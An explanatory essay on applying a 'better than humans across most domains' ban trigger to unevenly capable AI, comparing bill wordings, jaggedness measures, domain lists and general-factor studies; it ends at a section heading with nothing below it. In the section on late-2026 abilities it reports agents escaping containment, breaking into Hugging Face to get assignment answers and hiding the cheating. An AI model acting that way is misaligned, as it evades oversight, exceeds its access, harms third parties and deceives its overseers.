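# Applying "better than humans across most domains" to AI systems with uneven abilities

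## What the test asks, and why uneven systems make it hard to apply

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would ban or halt its development once a system is better than humans across most domains. A domain is one of the areas in which somebody compares the system with people, such as mathematics or law. The trigger is the condition in a law or agreement that, once met, requires development to stop. Applying this trigger requires a yes or no answer, but present AI systems are far above people at some kinds of work and well below them at others. The answer therefore depends on what one compares, with whom, and how one combines the results.

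The current US example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* announced it as "forthcoming legislation" on 3 September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both bills went to committee, and neither has become law. An Associated Press report, Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), described the proposal as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)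 reports that Casar was still pushing for the ban on 30 November, the day Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published a rival outline that would slow frontier development without banning it.

The definition would matter a good deal if the Act passed. Individuals who recklessly broke the Act could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their authorization to operate and the assets tied to the violation, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A new federal department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

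### The wording of the triggers

The sponsors have described the ban in more than one way. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary released with the first announcement, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September they were describing an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The bill text is close to this later version. The journalist Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, paraphrases it as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Each version also has a separate test for systems able to disempower humanity.

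These small changes in wording could decide a case. A system that only equals humans can pass under "match or exceed" but not under "exceeds". A system that beat humans in six very different domains out of twenty might well cover "a broad range" of them, but not "most". Applying "most" also requires someone to say how many domains there are in total, which "a broad range" does not.

Another part of the same bill uses a more precise threshold. It would pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems whose training takes 10^25 or more computing operations, until the new department has staff and rules. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, but nobody can estimate in the same way whether the finished system will beat humans in most domains.

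Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection is strongest against a further prohibition that Casar stressed to reporters, on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The sponsors do describe present systems evading their developers' controls, but such behaviour doesn't establish whether those systems also beat humans across most domains.

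Other American bills use similar words for different purposes. S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of the largest systems to take part, but would not ban anything outright. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill, a system counts as superintelligent if it can work by itself for extended periods, if its thinking can "match or exceed" that of humans in most domains, and if it might be able to change itself to escape human control. All three conditions are required, so a system that passes the domain test but fails on autonomy falls outside the definition. Congress Docket, another site that summarises bills, gives the second condition as "superhuman cognitive performance across domains", which omits both "match" and "most". The bill's opening findings, in the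 copy on congress.wiki, refer to human-level capabilities in "virtually all domains", a stricter standard than "most domains" in the definition.

A third Senate bill, S. 2604, also in a copy on congress.wiki, uses nearly the same test for artificial general intelligence, which writers on AI usually treat as the stage before superintelligence. The bill applies the term to systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across "most cognitive tasks".

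Definitions used outside Congress tend to set a higher bar. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The threshold appears in the statement's preamble, which describes the companies' goal as systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The operative sentence, quoted in a draft of an earlier Sanders bill (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), contains no threshold and would keep the prohibition in place until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the term, used it to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

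| Text | Relation to humans | Breadth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban Act, summary of 3 September 2026 | match or exceed | a broad range of domains or tasks |
| Ban Act, press release of 23 September 2026 | exceed | most domains |
| S. 2938 | match or exceed | most domains, with two further conditions |
| S. 2604, on artificial general intelligence | match or exceed | most cognitive tasks |
| Future of Life Institute statement | significantly outperform all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks |
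| Bostrom | greatly exceed | virtually all domains of interest |

The word "superintelligence" does not by itself establish which systems qualify. Common Dreams reported that President Trump announced in September 2026 that government documents would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Under that usage, the term covers any AI system, including a spam filter.

### Jagged profiles

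Real AI systems have a jagged profile, meaning they are far better than humans in some domains and worse in others. As a result, they can meet one of the wordings in the table years before another. A system that was about equally good at everything would meet "most", "a broad range" and "virtually all" at nearly the same time, so the differences between the wordings would matter much less.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec described what is now called Moravec's paradox: machines could be superhuman at some tasks while struggling with others that seem basic, and high-level reasoning needed little computation compared with low-level perception. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) trace the idea from Moravec to language models in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, handled complex language tasks after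 seeing only a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues of how AI affects the productivity of knowledge workers. According to Morris and colleagues, the study found that workers' own sense of which tasks were difficult did not match which tasks AI could take over. This complicates a trigger because an examiner may fairly assume that a human who can do graduate mathematics can also read a floor plan, but cannot assume the same of an AI system. Strong results in a few hard domains are therefore weak evidence of how the system would perform in untested ones.

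Morris and colleagues go further and call jaggedness a structural property of current architectures and of scaling them up. The support they cite is mixed. Some researchers reported that large models acquire abilities that could not be predicted by extrapolating from smaller ones, but others replied that these sudden jumps are artefacts of the scoring. Work from 2013 on blind spots in neural networks fits the structural view better. It seems safe to expect systems to remain uneven for now, but much less safe to expect the same weak spots to persist, as the paper's own figures show.

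People's abilities are uneven too. Morris and colleagues therefore measure a model against a sample of people rather than an individual, and they count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern.

### Measuring jaggedness

Their measure starts with one task at a time. Take the model's score x, subtract the average score μ of the human sample, and divide by σ, the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how widely people differ. The result is a z-score: the number of standard deviations by which the model stands above or below the average person in the sample. Then clip it at a limit C:

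z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

With C = 3, a model that scores eight standard deviations above the human mean gets a 3. This clipping keeps one very large lead from outweighing all the other results, but the paper acknowledges that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary. It suggests setting the ceiling at a percentile of human performance, such as the 99th (a z-score of 2.3) or the 99.9th (3.1).

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all N tasks, where z̄′ is their average:

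J = √[ (1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

J ranges from 0, for a perfectly even profile, up to C. Leads and deficits do not cancel out, so a model that is very good at one task and very bad at another gets a high J.

As an example, the paper compares two Google models with people on two tests. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics competition for strong school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. On AIME, the human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On the puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below the human average. Gemini 3 Pro, the next generation, scored 14.25 on AIME and 75% on the puzzles.

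| Model | Mathematics (z′) | Visual reasoning (z′) | Average | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The two tasks only illustrate the method. With two tasks, J is half the gap between the two scores, and Morris and colleagues do not endorse these benchmarks or claim to have measured either model's overall jaggedness. The paper also treats the mathematics average as an expert one and the puzzle average as an ordinary human one, so 1.99 and −1.02 are measured against different groups of people.

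Even a full version, with dozens of tasks and matched samples, would not settle whether a system meets the trigger, because J measures the spread of a system's abilities and not their level. A model that is equally bad at everything scores 0, as does one that is equally superb at everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the human average on one of the two tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro beat it on both, while J fell by 0.6 from the first model to the second. Judged by these two tasks alone, the system became more even by crossing the line that a "most domains" trigger would draw. A falling J therefore doesn't show that a trigger is far off, since J can fall because the last human advantages are disappearing.

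### How uneven systems are in late 2026

The most striking recent evidence of a peak comes from computer security. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI programs that act on their own towards a goal) escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents tried to hide their cheating. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says that they exchanged tens of thousands of messages and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. In their press release of 23 September, preserved in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors name two more peaks, saying that AI models can create viruses never seen before and automate research towards smarter AI.

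Sponsors of a ban have an incentive to list what AI systems do best and leave out what they do badly. Their examples also don't compare the systems with people. A break-in shows that a group of agents succeeded once, under particular conditions, but it doesn't show how often a human security team with the same time and access would have succeeded.

Measured comparisons give a more modest picture. Gemini 3 Pro's 14.25 on AIME was more than double the human average of 6.24, but its 75% on the visual puzzles was less than half a standard deviation above the average for ordinary people. In January 2026, Morris and colleagues still cited several studies in which leading models failed at cognitive tasks that most people find relatively simple. A list of such weaknesses may be out of date within a year. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored a full standard deviation below the human average on the visual puzzles,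 and the next model generation scored above it.

These results are on different scales. Somebody has to decide how to compare a break-in, a competition score and a percentage of puzzles solved before combining them in one count of domains won and lost.

### Seven choices

Anyone who applies the test has to answer seven questions. The published descriptions of the Act touch on only two of them, in the phrase about easy modification and the word "most".

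1. The list of domains. Somebody has to say what is on it, how finely to divide it, and whether physical work belongs there.
2. The humans. The human baseline, meaning the measured performance of the people with whom one compares the system, could come from average adults, working professionals or the best specialists alive.
3. The system. A bare model can do less than the same model with scaffolding, the software around it that supplies memory, tools and planning.
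4. Cost and speed. A system may beat a professional only at a hundred times the price, or do slightly worse work in a thousandth of the time.
5. The weights. A weight is the share of the total that a domain contributes, and equal shares are a choice like any other.
6. The combining rule, which is the formula that turns many domain results into one number or verdict.
7. The cut-off, the value of the combined result at which the trigger is met.

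### System X

An invented example, System X, can show how changing one of these choices at a time affects the verdict. Its figures are not estimates of any real model. System X has uneven abilities, measured in each domain by its win rate, which is the share of head-to-head comparisons it wins against the chosen human. Here that human is a median professional, someone in the middle of the range of people who do the work for a living. A win rate above 50% counts as better than the human. In law and finance, for example, System X wins 65% of comparisons against the median lawyer or financier.

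| Domain | Win rate against a median professional (%) | Better than the professional? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 95 | yes |
| Software and security | 90 | yes |
| Writing and translation | 80 | yes |
| Persuasion and sales | 75 | yes |
| Scientific research | 70 | yes |
| Law and finance | 65 | yes |
| Visual and spatial design | 40 | no |
| Managing and caring for people | 30 | no |
| Running projects that last months | 20 | no |
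| Physical work (outside the base case) | 5 | no |

The base case leaves out physical work, gives the other nine domains equal weight, ignores cost and speed, and counts the domains that System X wins. System X wins six of the nine, which is most of them, so on these settings it meets the trigger in the version of 23 September, and the Act would ban it.

System X would very probably meet the earlier version too, since six domains ranging from mathematics to sales are a broad range by any ordinary reading. The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" makes no difference here, because no win rate is exactly 50. System X fails Bostrom's "virtually all" and the Future of Life Institute's "essentially all" because it loses a third of the domains. Whether it meets S. 2938's definition is less clear. The same six wins satisfy the bill's domain condition, but the bill also requires that a system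 can operate autonomously for long periods, and System X's weakest non-physical domain is running projects that last months.

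## Drawing up the list of domains

System X beats humans in six of nine domains, but that count depends on how the examiner divided its abilities. Another list could draw the boundaries elsewhere or use a different kind of category. Morris and colleagues suggest that an examiner could list cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding and writing, or the tasks for which people already use AI. They don't recommend one kind of list for every purpose, because a software company and a policymaker want to know different things. A legal trigger needs a single list, and the choice affects which systems it covers.

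### Mental faculties

The dominant scheme psychologists use to divide the human mind into measurable abilities is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has three levels. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes a single general intelligence factor at the top, broad abilities such as memory and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. An examiner who follows the theory could therefore defend a list of one domain, ten or twenty, or several dozen.

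*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the middle level. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for it in ten equally weighted domains. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, also lists ten abilities, which it calls faculties. Both lists draw on research into human cognition, but few of their entries match.

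| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | three domains: working memory, long-term storage, long-term retrieval | one faculty |
| General knowledge | one domain | part of memory |
| Sight and hearing | two domains | one faculty, perception |
| Reading and writing | one domain | parts of perception and generation |
| Mathematics | one domain | no faculty of its own |
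| Reasoning and planning | one domain | two faculties: reasoning, executive functions |
| Understanding other people | one of five parts of reasoning | one faculty, social cognition |
| Attention, and knowledge of one's own thinking | no domain of their own | two faculties |
| Speed | one domain | measured separately |

A system that is very bad at understanding other people falls short of humans in one of the ten faculties on the DeepMind list. On the other list, it does badly in one of the five parts of reasoning, and it could still beat humans in reasoning as a whole by doing well in the other four.

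The DeepMind list also counts some abilities more than once. Eight of its faculties are basic, while problem solving and social cognition each combine several of the others. A system that reasons badly will probably fall short of humans on reasoning and therefore on problem solving too. This overlap does little harm in diagnosis, the framework's purpose, but it distorts a count of the domains in which a system outperforms humans.

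Hendrycks and colleagues list 47 narrower abilities one level below their ten domains. Ten of these belong to speed, including reading speed and reaction time, and only two belong to long-term retrieval. Speed therefore makes up a tenth of the list when counted by domain, but more than a fifth when counted by these narrower abilities.

Lists of faculties are good for exposing gaps that ordinary tests miss. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, got full marks for mathematics on the ten-domain test but none for storing new long-term memories. The lists show less clearly whether a gap matters in practice. A legislator who reads that a system falls short on "metacognition", for example, doesn't learn what work it can't do. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks, but they say researchers still need to demonstrate such links.

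Abilities that humans lack are hard to place in a list of domains based on human cognition. Burnell and colleagues give the example of lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They also point out that language models take in text directly, whereas people have to see, hear or feel it. For text, they use reading as the human equivalent, so a system should understand a passage at least as well as a person who reads it on a page. Lidar could be handled similarly, by comparing the system's distance judgments with those of a person relying on eyesight.

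Some abilities may have no human equivalent. Morris and colleagues warn that a score measured against humans may become infinite on a task no human can do. In a simple count of domains, such a task would be an automatic win for the system. Three of them would raise System X from six domains out of nine to nine out of twelve, although it would be no better at anything people do. The wording of the Ban Act is a reason to leave them out, since a system can exceed "human cognitive performance" only where there is human performance to exceed.

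### Skills and occupations

System X's own list consists of practical skills, such as law and finance or writing and translation. Governments already keep much longer lists of this kind for employment purposes. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, contains 232 work activities according to Morris and colleagues, and ESCO, the European Commission's classification, contains about 14,000 skills. To be better than humans at most entries, a system would have to outperform them at no fewer than 117 activities in O*NET or more than 7,000 skills in ESCO.

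Practical skills are easier than faculties for outsiders to interpret. An employer or a judge knows roughly what it means for a system to translate better than a professional, and many existing AI tests already measure such skills. But nobody is going to run 14,000 comparisons with human professionals, so somebody has to pick a subset of the skills, and Morris and colleagues concede that the choice may not be fully principled. Occupational lists also change as work changes. If AI takes over most translation, a later edition might drop translation as a separate skill or divide it into several kinds of checking, which would change the number of skills at which the same system beats humans.

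These lists describe work that people do, so they omit tasks that nobody could do, such as comparing every sentence in ten million documents within an hour. A system's advantage at such tasks would appear only indirectly, through better results in law or research. This omission is tolerable in a test of whether a system beats humans, because the indirect gains still count.

### Observed uses

A third possibility is to list what people ask AI systems to do. Several research groups have studied how individuals and businesses use these systems, and Morris and colleagues think a list based on such data might be especially valuable to policymakers. It would cover tasks that matter to somebody now and would not require a theory of the mind. It would also include abilities that humans lack, if customers had a use for them.

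But people tend to use a tool for what it does well. If a system is bad at running long projects, few customers will keep using it for them, so they will make up little or none of the usage data. A list of domains drawn from that data would consist largely of the system's strengths, which would almost guarantee that the system beat humans in "most" of them.

This kind of list would also come too late for the Ban Act, which is meant to prevent a superintelligent system from being developed at all. Morris and colleagues call the list a lagging one, because the data exist only after people have started using the system. Records from older systems could fill the gap, but they would provide little information about abilities those systems lacked.

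A list of practical skills seems the best of the three starting points for a halt trigger. Usage data could help show which skills are missing from the list, and tests of faculties could help explain why a system fails at some skills. None of this determines how finely to divide the skills.

### Splitting and merging domains

If an examiner replaces the mathematics domain with algebra, geometry and probability, and System X is better than the median professional at all three, its result rises from 6 of 9 to 8 of 11 without any change in its abilities. Another examiner might merge mathematics, software and scientific research into one technical domain, which gives 4 of 7. A third might divide managing and caring for people into management, teaching and nursing. System X loses all three, so its result falls to 6 of 11.

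| List | Domains won | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base list | 6 of 9 | 67% |
| Mathematics split into three | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| Mathematics, software and science merged | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| Work with people split into three | 6 of 11 | 55% |
| Technical domains merged and work with people split | 4 of 9 | 44% |

System X still wins most domains after any one of the first three changes, but not when the examiner both merges the technical domains and divides work with people into several. That last list is reasonable, since management, teaching and nursing are separate professions with separate training, and much of modern science consists of mathematics and programming. A company that wanted to avoid the trigger could defend the list in public, and a campaigner who wanted the opposite verdict could defend splitting mathematics.

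Voting theorists have studied a similar problem. In an election, clones are candidates so alike that no voter ranks anyone else between them. A voting rule satisfies independence of clones if adding another clone never changes the result, except perhaps which of the clones wins. Plurality voting lacks this property because two similar candidates can split the vote and allow a third to win.

The parallel between elections and domains is loose. In a count of domains, the candidates are the system and the human, and each domain is more like a voter. Splitting mathematics into three domains is like giving one voter three ballots. Election theory can't be applied directly, because an election rightly gives two like-minded voters two votes. But its requirement that near-copies should not gain influence by being numerous still applies to domains.

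Berriaud (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, applies that requirement to weights, with tasks in an AI benchmark as one example. He looks for weighting functions that treat elements symmetrically, change smoothly when an element moves, and make similar elements share weight. If mathematics had a ninth of the total weight before the split, and its three parts were exact copies of one another, each part would get a twenty-seventh, and System X would be back at six ninths.

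However, the method needs a distance between every pair of domains. If mathematics, software and science are far apart, System X's share stays near 6/9. If they are close enough to count as one domain, the share falls to about 4/7. Clone-proof weights would stop people from padding the list with obvious duplicates, but someone would still have to decide how similar mathematics is to software.

### How many separate abilities there are

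One could try to answer that from data. If models that are good at mathematics are always good at software too, perhaps the two tests measure the same ability. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people's scores on very different mental tests tended to rise and fall together, and he proposed a single general factor, g, to explain it. This factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

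The calculation starts with a table of scores in which N models are the rows and K tests are the columns. After rescaling each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, one has a matrix Z, and the correlations between the tests are

R = ZᵀZ / (N − 1)

The eigenvalues of R, written λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_K, measure how much of the variation lies along each of K uncorrelated directions. The first direction's share of the variance is λ₁ / Σλ. A related formula estimates how many separate dimensions the tests have:

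d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The value of d ranges from 1, if all K tests rank the models identically, to K, if the tests are unrelated. Krakauer calculated d for 19 models with scores on five tests: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The eigenvalues were 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. The first direction therefore had 90% of the variance, and d was about 1.2, so by this measure the five apparently different domains amount to little more than one.

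Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. The models they tested were mostly from the GPT-3 generation, and the statistical fit was somewhat poor. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one dominant factor in a far larger sample, according to Krakauer's summary.

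Most of the newer analyses favour one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports one across ten widely used benchmarks, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports one across six kinds of creative work.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance explained | Factors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 tasks | 82% by all three | 3 |
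| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 benchmarks | about 66% | 1 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% | 1 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% | 1 |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% | 1 |

Not every recent result fits. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but up to three factors are larger than random data of the same size would produce. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) finds five factors using the same comparison. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) finds a single factor, but two tests that both depend on knowledge have some overlap that this factor doesn't explain.

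The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to changes in the models researchers compare and to benchmark sets that cover too few kinds of cognitive tasks. The narrow coverage matters more for a halt trigger. The tests in Krakauer's analysis and in the 2023 study include nothing like managing a team, caring for a patient or running a project for months. A factor extracted from mathematics, coding and question answering can't show that System X's weakest domains should be grouped with its strongest ones.

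Comparing old models with new ones also inflates the first factor. GPT-2, from 2019, does worse than a 2025 model at nearly everything, so a sample that contains both will show high correlations whatever the tests measure. Krakauer estimated the effect by fitting a straight line to each test's scores over time and analysing what was left. The first factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, which is still very large.

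He also reports a fall to 64% among models released after September 2024, when companies began to train models for long chains of reasoning, but that figure comes from four models, too few to establish a second factor. Krakauer also argues that, once the general factor is removed, ability in one area comes at the expense of another, because the remaining correlations average −0.24. This is weak evidence, because his five tests contribute almost equally to the general factor, so removing it forces each model's remaining scores to add up to nearly zero. With five tests, that alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

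Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines 39 benchmarks into one capability index. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component captured about half the variance in scores. A second component, of borderline significance, separated models that are good at acting on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from those with the opposite profile. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, which had concentrated on coding agents.

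Epoch AI suggests that the dominant component may reflect either a single deep ability that improves everything else or many unrelated abilities that companies improve together because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same in either case. The distinctive profile of the Claude models is some evidence for the second explanation, though Epoch AI does not consider it strong. If the second explanation is right, a general factor partly reflects what companies have chosen to train, and a domain that nobody pays to improve could lag for years.

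### Why a general factor does not settle the list

Epoch AI's page on benchmark correlations reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. The figure is nearly as high for tests from different categories (0.68) as for tests from the same one (0.79), although the page swaps these two numbers in one place. These correlations might suggest that the list of domains hardly matters, if any reasonable set of tests ranks the models in nearly the same order.

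That works for ranking models against each other, but a halt trigger depends on how a model compares with people, which correlations across models don't measure. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 in mathematics and 10, 20 and 30 in managing people, while the median professional scores 50 in both. The two domains are perfectly correlated across the models, and one factor explains all the variance. Yet every model beats the professional in mathematics and none does in management.

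The same point holds in general. Let gᵢ be the general ability of model i, and suppose that it completely determines the model's score in each domain j:

xᵢⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼgᵢ, with bⱼ > 0

If the human score in that domain is hⱼ, the model beats the human when

gᵢ > (hⱼ − aⱼ) / bⱼ

The right-hand side is the level of general ability at which models overtake people in domain j. This level need not be the same in every domain. A perfect general factor only means that every model overtakes people in the domains in the same order.

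Even if AI ability were entirely one-dimensional, so that models overtook humans in one domain after another in a fixed order, when the trigger is met would still depend on the list. With nine domains, a model beats humans in most of them once it overtakes them in the fifth. If an examiner splits the first domain in the order into three, the list has eleven entries and the model needs six, which it reaches at what was originally the fourth domain. Splitting the last domain into three instead delays the trigger until the sixth. Splitting and merging domains could therefore bring a halt forward or delay it by several generations of models.

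Haznitrama and colleagues provide some evidence that the human comparison varies in this way. Besides analysing the 156 models, they gave ten models three tests that neuropsychologists use on people. The models' average results correlated strongly (0.86) with their standing on ordinary benchmarks. But only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did relatively well and badly on roughly the same parts of the tests as people did. The other eight either showed no such agreement or tended to do relatively better where people struggled. The human group had only eleven members, so the exact figures are uncertain.

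The format of a task made a large difference to scores. In one test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid looking in the same place twice. People who could see their earlier moves scored about 0.98 out of 1. GPT-5, which also had access to its earlier moves, scored 0.63 from pictures alone and 0.99 from pictures with text. On puzzles that require inferring a rule, people scored 0.81 with pictures and about 0.44 with strings of symbols, whereas the models generally did better with text. An examiner who lists "abstract reasoning" as one domain has to choose a format, and that choice may decide whether the system outperforms people.

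Correlations across models are therefore a poor measure of distance for Berriaud's clone-proof weights. On Krakauer's figures, five tests would count as nearly one domain, and it makes little sense to ask whether a system wins most of one domain. A better guide might be whether the same people do both kinds of work. Algebra and geometry would then stay together, since mathematicians learn both, while nursing and teaching would be separate. Law and finance, which the base list combines and System X wins, would also be separate. These extra wins would partly offset System X's extra losses from splitting the work-with-people domain.

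## Leaving physical work out of the comparison

System X's base list leaves out physical work, where the system wins only 5% of comparisons. Most published definitions also leave it out, usually by limiting the comparison to "cognitive" or "non-physical" tasks, but what those words exclude varies from one definition to another.

### Which definitions leave it out

The practice of leaving out physical work is about as old as the popular use of the term AGI. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who spread the term among computer scientists, described AGI as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, according to *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The scale of AGI levels in this earlier Google DeepMind paper also covers only non-physical tasks. METR, which tests AI systems, uses the term in its briefing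 *AGI* for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* includes any job that people do mainly by computer or over the phone.

Other definitions include physical work, or seem to. OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which seems to cover physical jobs such as plumbing. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include robots, because it closed its robotics division in 2021, but the closure did not necessarily change what the charter means. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) describes two tests that clearly include physical work. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple,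 proposed testing whether a machine can enter an average American home and make coffee.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Morris and colleagues observe that physical abilities lag behind the others, and treat them as a useful addition to a system's generality but not a requirement for AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this exclusion unexplained and point out that physical tasks seem no harder than other tasks to turn into tests. "Unexplained" is a little unfair, since Morris and colleagues do mention the lag. But the lag, which Moravec's paradox would lead one to expect, is a poor reason by itself to exclude physical tasks, just as poor performance at mathematics would be a poor reason to exclude mathematics.

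The word "cognitive" doesn't reliably exclude physical work either. Burnell and colleagues include motor control in their framework of ten cognitive faculties, and define it as the ability to control a body or robotic actuators. Three people helped write both that framework and the 2023 paper that leaves physical tasks out.

In the Ban Act, as Common Dreams quotes its sponsors, "cognitive" describes the performance, not the domains. LegisLetter's summary of S. 2938 uses the same word order. A court could therefore keep surgery or nursing on the list of domains and compare only the thinking each involves, or decide they are not cognitive domains and drop them.

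### Body, control and knowledge

A system that can't do a physical job may not have a body, such as a robot with arms and wheels. It may have a body but lack the motor control to move it accurately. Or it may lack the knowledge and perception the job needs. A plumber, for example, has to know which valve to close and see whether the joint still leaks.

An examiner can find out why a system fails at a physical job by having a person replace part of it. If a person can do the job by operating the same robot remotely, the robot's body is good enough. If a person can do the job well with their own hands by following the system's instructions, the system has the knowledge and lacks only the means to act on it.

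*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) used the same objects to test control and knowledge on a real robot. π0.5, a general-purpose control model, put a computer mouse on a plate in all five attempts, but failed all five when asked to pick out the thing that controls a cursor. It also put a doll in a basket every time, but never identified the doll as something a child sleeps with. Over four tasks of each kind, π0.5 succeeded in 95% of attempts at simple placement and in none of those that required general knowledge. Pigey, the paper's own system, succeeded in every attempt at both kinds. Five attempts per task are too few to establish that Pigey is reliable, but π0.5's drop from 95% to zero is too large to attribute to chance.

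A definition that excludes "physical work" would ignore both of π0.5's results, although only the first is about moving an arm.

### Borderline jobs

A surgeon decides whether to operate, plans the operation, recognises unexpected bleeding and moves the instruments. Only the last is motor work. In robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and a machine holds the instruments, so the machine would serve as the body of an AI system that sent the same signals. One could argue that such an operation is a job done by computer and so falls within Keep the Future Human's definition. METR's "non-physical work" would probably exclude it.

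**Laboratory work.** Designing an experiment and interpreting its results are cognitive work, while handling samples is physical. Automated laboratories make this division less clear, because a scientist can send the equipment a procedure as a file. System X's win rate of 70% in scientific research might be much lower if the examiner required it to do the bench work. Its 30% in managing and caring for people might also be lower if physical tasks were included, since nurses lift and wash patients. An examiner who wants to leave out physical work therefore has to remove the tenth domain and parts of several others.

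In driving, the car does the physical work and needs only a few commands. The hard part is seeing what is on the road and predicting what it will do, quickly enough to respond. Excluding driving as physical leaves out something software can already do, so the exclusion doesn't always make a system look stronger.

The forum post *Embodiment is indispensable for AGI* asks whether an AI that manages chefs would count as AGI if a human did the cooking. For a halt trigger, one could compare the same cook's results under the system's direction and under a professional chef's. Because the cook is the same, the difference would mostly measure knowledge, perception and the ability to explain.

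### What robots could do in 2025 and 2026

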